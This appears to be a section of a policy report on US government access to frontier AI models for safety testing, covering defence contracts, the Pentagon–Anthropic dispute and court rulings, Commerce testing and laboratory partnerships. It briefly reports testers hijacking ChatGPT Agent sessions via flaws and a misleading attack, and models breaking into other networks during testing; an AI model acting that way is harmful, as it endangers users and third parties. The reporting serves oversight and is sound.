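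Spending may have been far below the $200 million ceiling on each agreement. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reports that the office committed $1.9 million to OpenAI at the start. After OpenAI's agreement was extended to June 2027, the contract database HigherGov listed its potential value as $1,999,999, about 1% of the announced ceiling. That record may leave out later orders. If it is nearly complete, OpenAI had little money to lose by refusing a contract term, and the prospect of later military business probably mattered more.

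The agreements are other transaction agreements, so the department has only the rights it negotiated. Anthropic said it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", help officials anticipate hostile uses of AI, and exchange "performance data" with them. The performance data could reveal safety problems. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the department may copy the fine-tuned models, examine their weights or show them to outside testers.

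More of the terms became public in September 2026. The Intercept (2026) had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages about the four agreements, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes one passage on safety from the contracts, which says the companies "can help DoD gain a better understanding of the risks" of upcoming models.

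This could give officials early warning of a dangerous ability, but the quoted wording sets no test, deadline or duty to disclose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, questioned whether the companies were fit to help build guardrails, citing disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

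Another document would have weakened safeguards. The Intercept (2026) reported that a modification of OpenAI's agreement called for a custom tool with "minimal refusal rates". According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of that report, *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), OpenAI and the government both signed a document on 6 February agreeing to the modification. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement omits it. The department says no current contract contains the phrase.

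The Intercept's request had excluded drafts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the department seems to have proposed the phrase, using its position as a buyer to ask for fewer refusals.

### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

Military and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 and received a dedicated version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Much of what is known about these arrangements comes from the litigation that followed. The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

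#### How the department tested Claude

Anthropic supplied each model to the department or to one of its contractors. Before anyone could use a new model in operations, the department and outside cloud providers ran their own security tests and evaluations. They gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic responded to requests and feedback but did not run or supervise the evaluations.

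The department could evaluate Claude without a broad data licence because it controlled the systems on which Claude would run and could withhold approval from a model it had not tested. The court described tests of the model's behaviour but did not say whether officials could examine the weights directly.

After deployment, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores either. The department would therefore have learned little about its own use of Claude from a clause requiring the company to report incidents. Such a clause would have been more useful for learning about failures that Anthropic found in its laboratory or at other customers.

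#### The demand for all lawful uses

The department's version of Anthropic's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

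In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

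Anthropic gave two main reasons for refusing. It said that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

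The department argued that elected and appointed officials should decide how the military uses its tools, as long as the use is legal. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception. Having to call would be a serious weakness in a weapon or an intelligence system, where a few minutes can matter.

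Officials also worried that Claude might refuse a task or that Anthropic might change the model. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

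The department also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the conversation to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

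Both sides had reasonable concerns. A military can't plan operations if a supplier might add new limits halfway through a campaign. But a developer usually knows best how its model fails, so its warning that the model is too unreliable for autonomous killing is also safety information. A contract term allowing every lawful use gives the buyer no reason to act on that warning.

#### The order to stop using Claude

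On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act against it, if it refused. The threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

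Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began removing Claude within days.

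Hegseth's announcement was broader than the position the government later defended in court. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers said defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. By then, many contractors had begun to reconsider their use of Claude, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted the company with concerns.

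The department made the label official on 3 March, under two statutes. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here". Anthropic sued five days later.

#### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to challenge the two designations in separate courts.

The first designation relied on section 3252 of title 10, a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert military information systems. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked this designation and the orders to stop using Claude. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and set the designation aside.

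Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model. The government first warned that the company might shut Claude off during an operation, and later argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public.

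She did not order the department to buy anything from Anthropic, and it could still choose another supplier.

The second designation relied on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review this designation. The court's April order left the exclusion in force during the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchases in wartime.

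At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said trust was the main issue and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product so that it fails to do what the user wants. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department will need new versions.

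Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deliberate subversion and deception, because it lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, and so would not apply to an honest supplier that states its restrictions openly. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The different statutes explain much of the courts' disagreement, but not their disagreement about free speech. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. On free speech, the appeals judges held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation partly supports each court. It says the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

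The appeals ruling matters for safeguards beyond the two in dispute. If motive is irrelevant, a developer that trains its model to refuse to help with pathogens might also count as manipulating it. The government would still have to show a national security risk and consider milder measures, but the developer could not rely on its good intentions.

Thayer (2026) defends the department's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

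Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

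#### After the October purchasing agreement

On 27 October GSA, the government's central buyer, announced an expanded agreement with Anthropic for the rest of the government. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that agencies get 40% off and pay for what they use, with no minimum purchase. The earlier deal cost $1 per user. Civilian agencies can now buy Claude at this negotiated discount, while the Defense Department excludes it from its supply chain as a security risk.

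The agreement sets no minimum purchase, so it guarantees Anthropic no income, and agencies that want a safety term have little spending to withhold. They could offer more business in exchange for the term.

#### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military work within hours of the February order. OpenAI lists limits on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two resemble the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater."

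Part of the difference is legal. OpenAI's published terms allow the department to use its models for all lawful purposes and base the limits mainly on existing law and policy. In early March the two sides tightened the wording on surveillance. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), the new text also covers personal data that the government buys commercially. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further contract change to use OpenAI's services.

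OpenAI also says that it runs the models in the cloud and keeps discretion over their safeguards, which would give it more technical control than Anthropic had over deployed versions of Claude. The department has therefore accepted OpenAI's control over safeguards but treated a similar power as a danger in its agreement with Anthropic. The department could reply that it trusts OpenAI more because OpenAI accepted the lawful-use term.

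On 1 May the department agreed with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their models on its classified networks. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the department left out Anthropic. Having several suppliers made it easier to exclude one.

The department used this bargaining power to remove limits. Another administration could use it to demand tests or incident reports, and the appeals ruling might help if officials could link a refusal to a security risk. But the developer could refuse those terms too. Anthropic refused to drop its limits although it expected a lasting ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The bargaining model described earlier includes only financial payoffs, so it would not have predicted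 this refusal.

### Testing without a purchase

The Commerce Department has obtained some of the deepest known access to AI models without buying them. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after their release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it continued to test models.

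Both companies described some results in September 2025. The centre's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. Combining these flaws with an attack that misleads the model let the testers take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic gave the centre and its British counterpart several versions of its safeguards, along with models that had none. It also shared documents on how the safeguards worked and data on how they scored each request. The testers could therefore compare models with and without safeguards, which GSA's new clause does not let agencies do.

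The government contributed skilled testers and, in some fields, classified knowledge. With this help, a developer can fix a flaw before criminals find it. The developer gives up little control, because it can stop cooperating if it dislikes the results.

NIST announced the 2024 agreements without publishing their text. The announcement did not specify how many days testers would get before a release or whether a developer had to fix the flaws testers found. Both companies' accounts describe flaws the companies had already addressed, so the accounts may give too favourable a picture of how the arrangement works when the government and a developer disagree.

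Voluntary access continued despite the dispute over Claude. In April 2026, while the Defense Department was still defending its designation, Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos, a new model it was offering for cybersecurity, and briefed officials, who wanted to know what the model could do. News reports cited in the California ruling said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos.

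### National laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department can offer developers things they can't easily buy, including nuclear weapons expertise and some of the world's fastest computers. Its National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's Claude for nuclear risks since 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic said that it and the agency had built a filter to distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The filter was correct 96% of the time in early tests.

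The secrecy around this work is justified because publishing the test questions could help someone build a weapon. As a result, though, outsiders must largely rely on the company and the agency for information about how well the filter works.

The laboratories are also large customers. Anthropic said in 2025 that Lawrence Livermore would make Claude available to more than 10,000 staff. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for use by researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories. Running a model on a government machine removes one practical obstacle to testing, but the laboratory would still need permission to fine-tune the model or examine its weights.

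A dispute elsewhere in government can interrupt such partnerships. After Trump's February order, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. Any safety research under the affected contracts would have stopped. A testing agreement kept separate from other purchases would be easier to protect from disputes over unrelated terms.

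The Genesis Mission could extend these partnerships considerably. The November 2025 order that created it required the Energy Department to connect federal data sets and laboratory computers in a single platform for scientific AI. It also required the department to write standard agreements for outside partners, covering subjects such as data use and model sharing, and to set policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation.

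These instructions cover most of the questions about data rights, but the order left the answers to later policies and agreements. For example, it did not specify who would own a model that a company trained on a laboratory's data. Its security requirements covered matters such as vetting users and protecting data, but it did not require safety tests of a company's own models as a condition of partnership.

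In December 2025 the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such memoranda usually record an intention to cooperate and leave binding terms for later contracts. The department could still add testing rights when a company asks for a valuable data set or a large block of computing time, but it would have less to bargain with after the company had trained its model on the data.

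### Federal land for data centres

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites for very large AI data centres. Private companies would lease the land and pay for construction. In return, they would get suitable sites and help with permits and grid connections, all of which were in short supply.

Under the order, companies that won leases would have to work with the AI Safety Institute to evaluate the national security and other serious risks of models developed or run at the sites. This condition depended on the use of public land, so it could have applied to a model built entirely with private money. The order also required security measures to protect the facilities and the models in them.

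President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and replaced it with one meant to speed up permits for data centres. The new order still offered federal land but dropped the evaluation condition. The Energy Department named its first four sites the next day, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, so the earlier condition had apparently not bound any developer.

So nobody knows whether developers would have accepted the condition. They might have accepted it to get a site with plenty of power, or built on private land instead. If a company had signed a lease containing the condition, that lease could have outlasted the order.

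### Where the access came from

| Arrangement | What the government offered | Known safety access or promise | Basis | Still secret or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence prototypes, 2025 | Up to $200 million each, probably much less at first | Help in forecasting the risks of new models | Negotiated promise | Data rights and most deliverables |
| Claude Gov | Purchases and secure networks | The department's own tests before using each model | Control over deployment | Whether testers could examine weights |
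| OpenAI's classified agreement, 2026 | Military business | Three limits on use | Negotiated promise | Most of the contract |
| Commerce Department testing | Expert testers | Tests before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | Voluntary agreement | Deadlines and duties to fix flaws |
| Genesis Mission | Data and computers | No required tests in the order | Partnership | Ownership and model-sharing terms |
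| Federal data-centre sites | Land and help with power | Evaluation of models at the sites, later revoked | Condition on using land | Whether developers would have agreed |

None of the government's known access to AI models came from a standard data licence. In the clearest examples, the Defense Department could test Claude because it decided what ran on its networks, and the Commerce Department could test models because developers agreed to let it. An unpublished contract could still contain a standard data licence, particularly for models fine-tuned on defence data.

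Political pressure affected all of these arrangements to some degree, which makes it less certain that they were voluntary. A developer that hopes for military contracts or fears an executive order may agree to tests it would otherwise refuse. The dispute with Anthropic may strengthen that fear. It may also make developers less willing to report a weakness if they think officials could use the report to label them a security risk.

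These cases are too few and too atypical to show how developers in general would respond to safety terms. They involve a handful of large companies with unusually strong bargaining positions, and most date from a period of less than two years. The parties also choose what to announce, and a company has more reason to publicise a test that found a fixable flaw than to disclose that it refused one.

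At least one leading developer has given government testers a model without safeguards, and at least one has refused a major customer's terms at great expense. These cases show that both are possible, but how often either happens is unknown. Unredacted data-rights and testing clauses from the four 2025 agreements would help, and the department could probably publish them without revealing how it uses the models.
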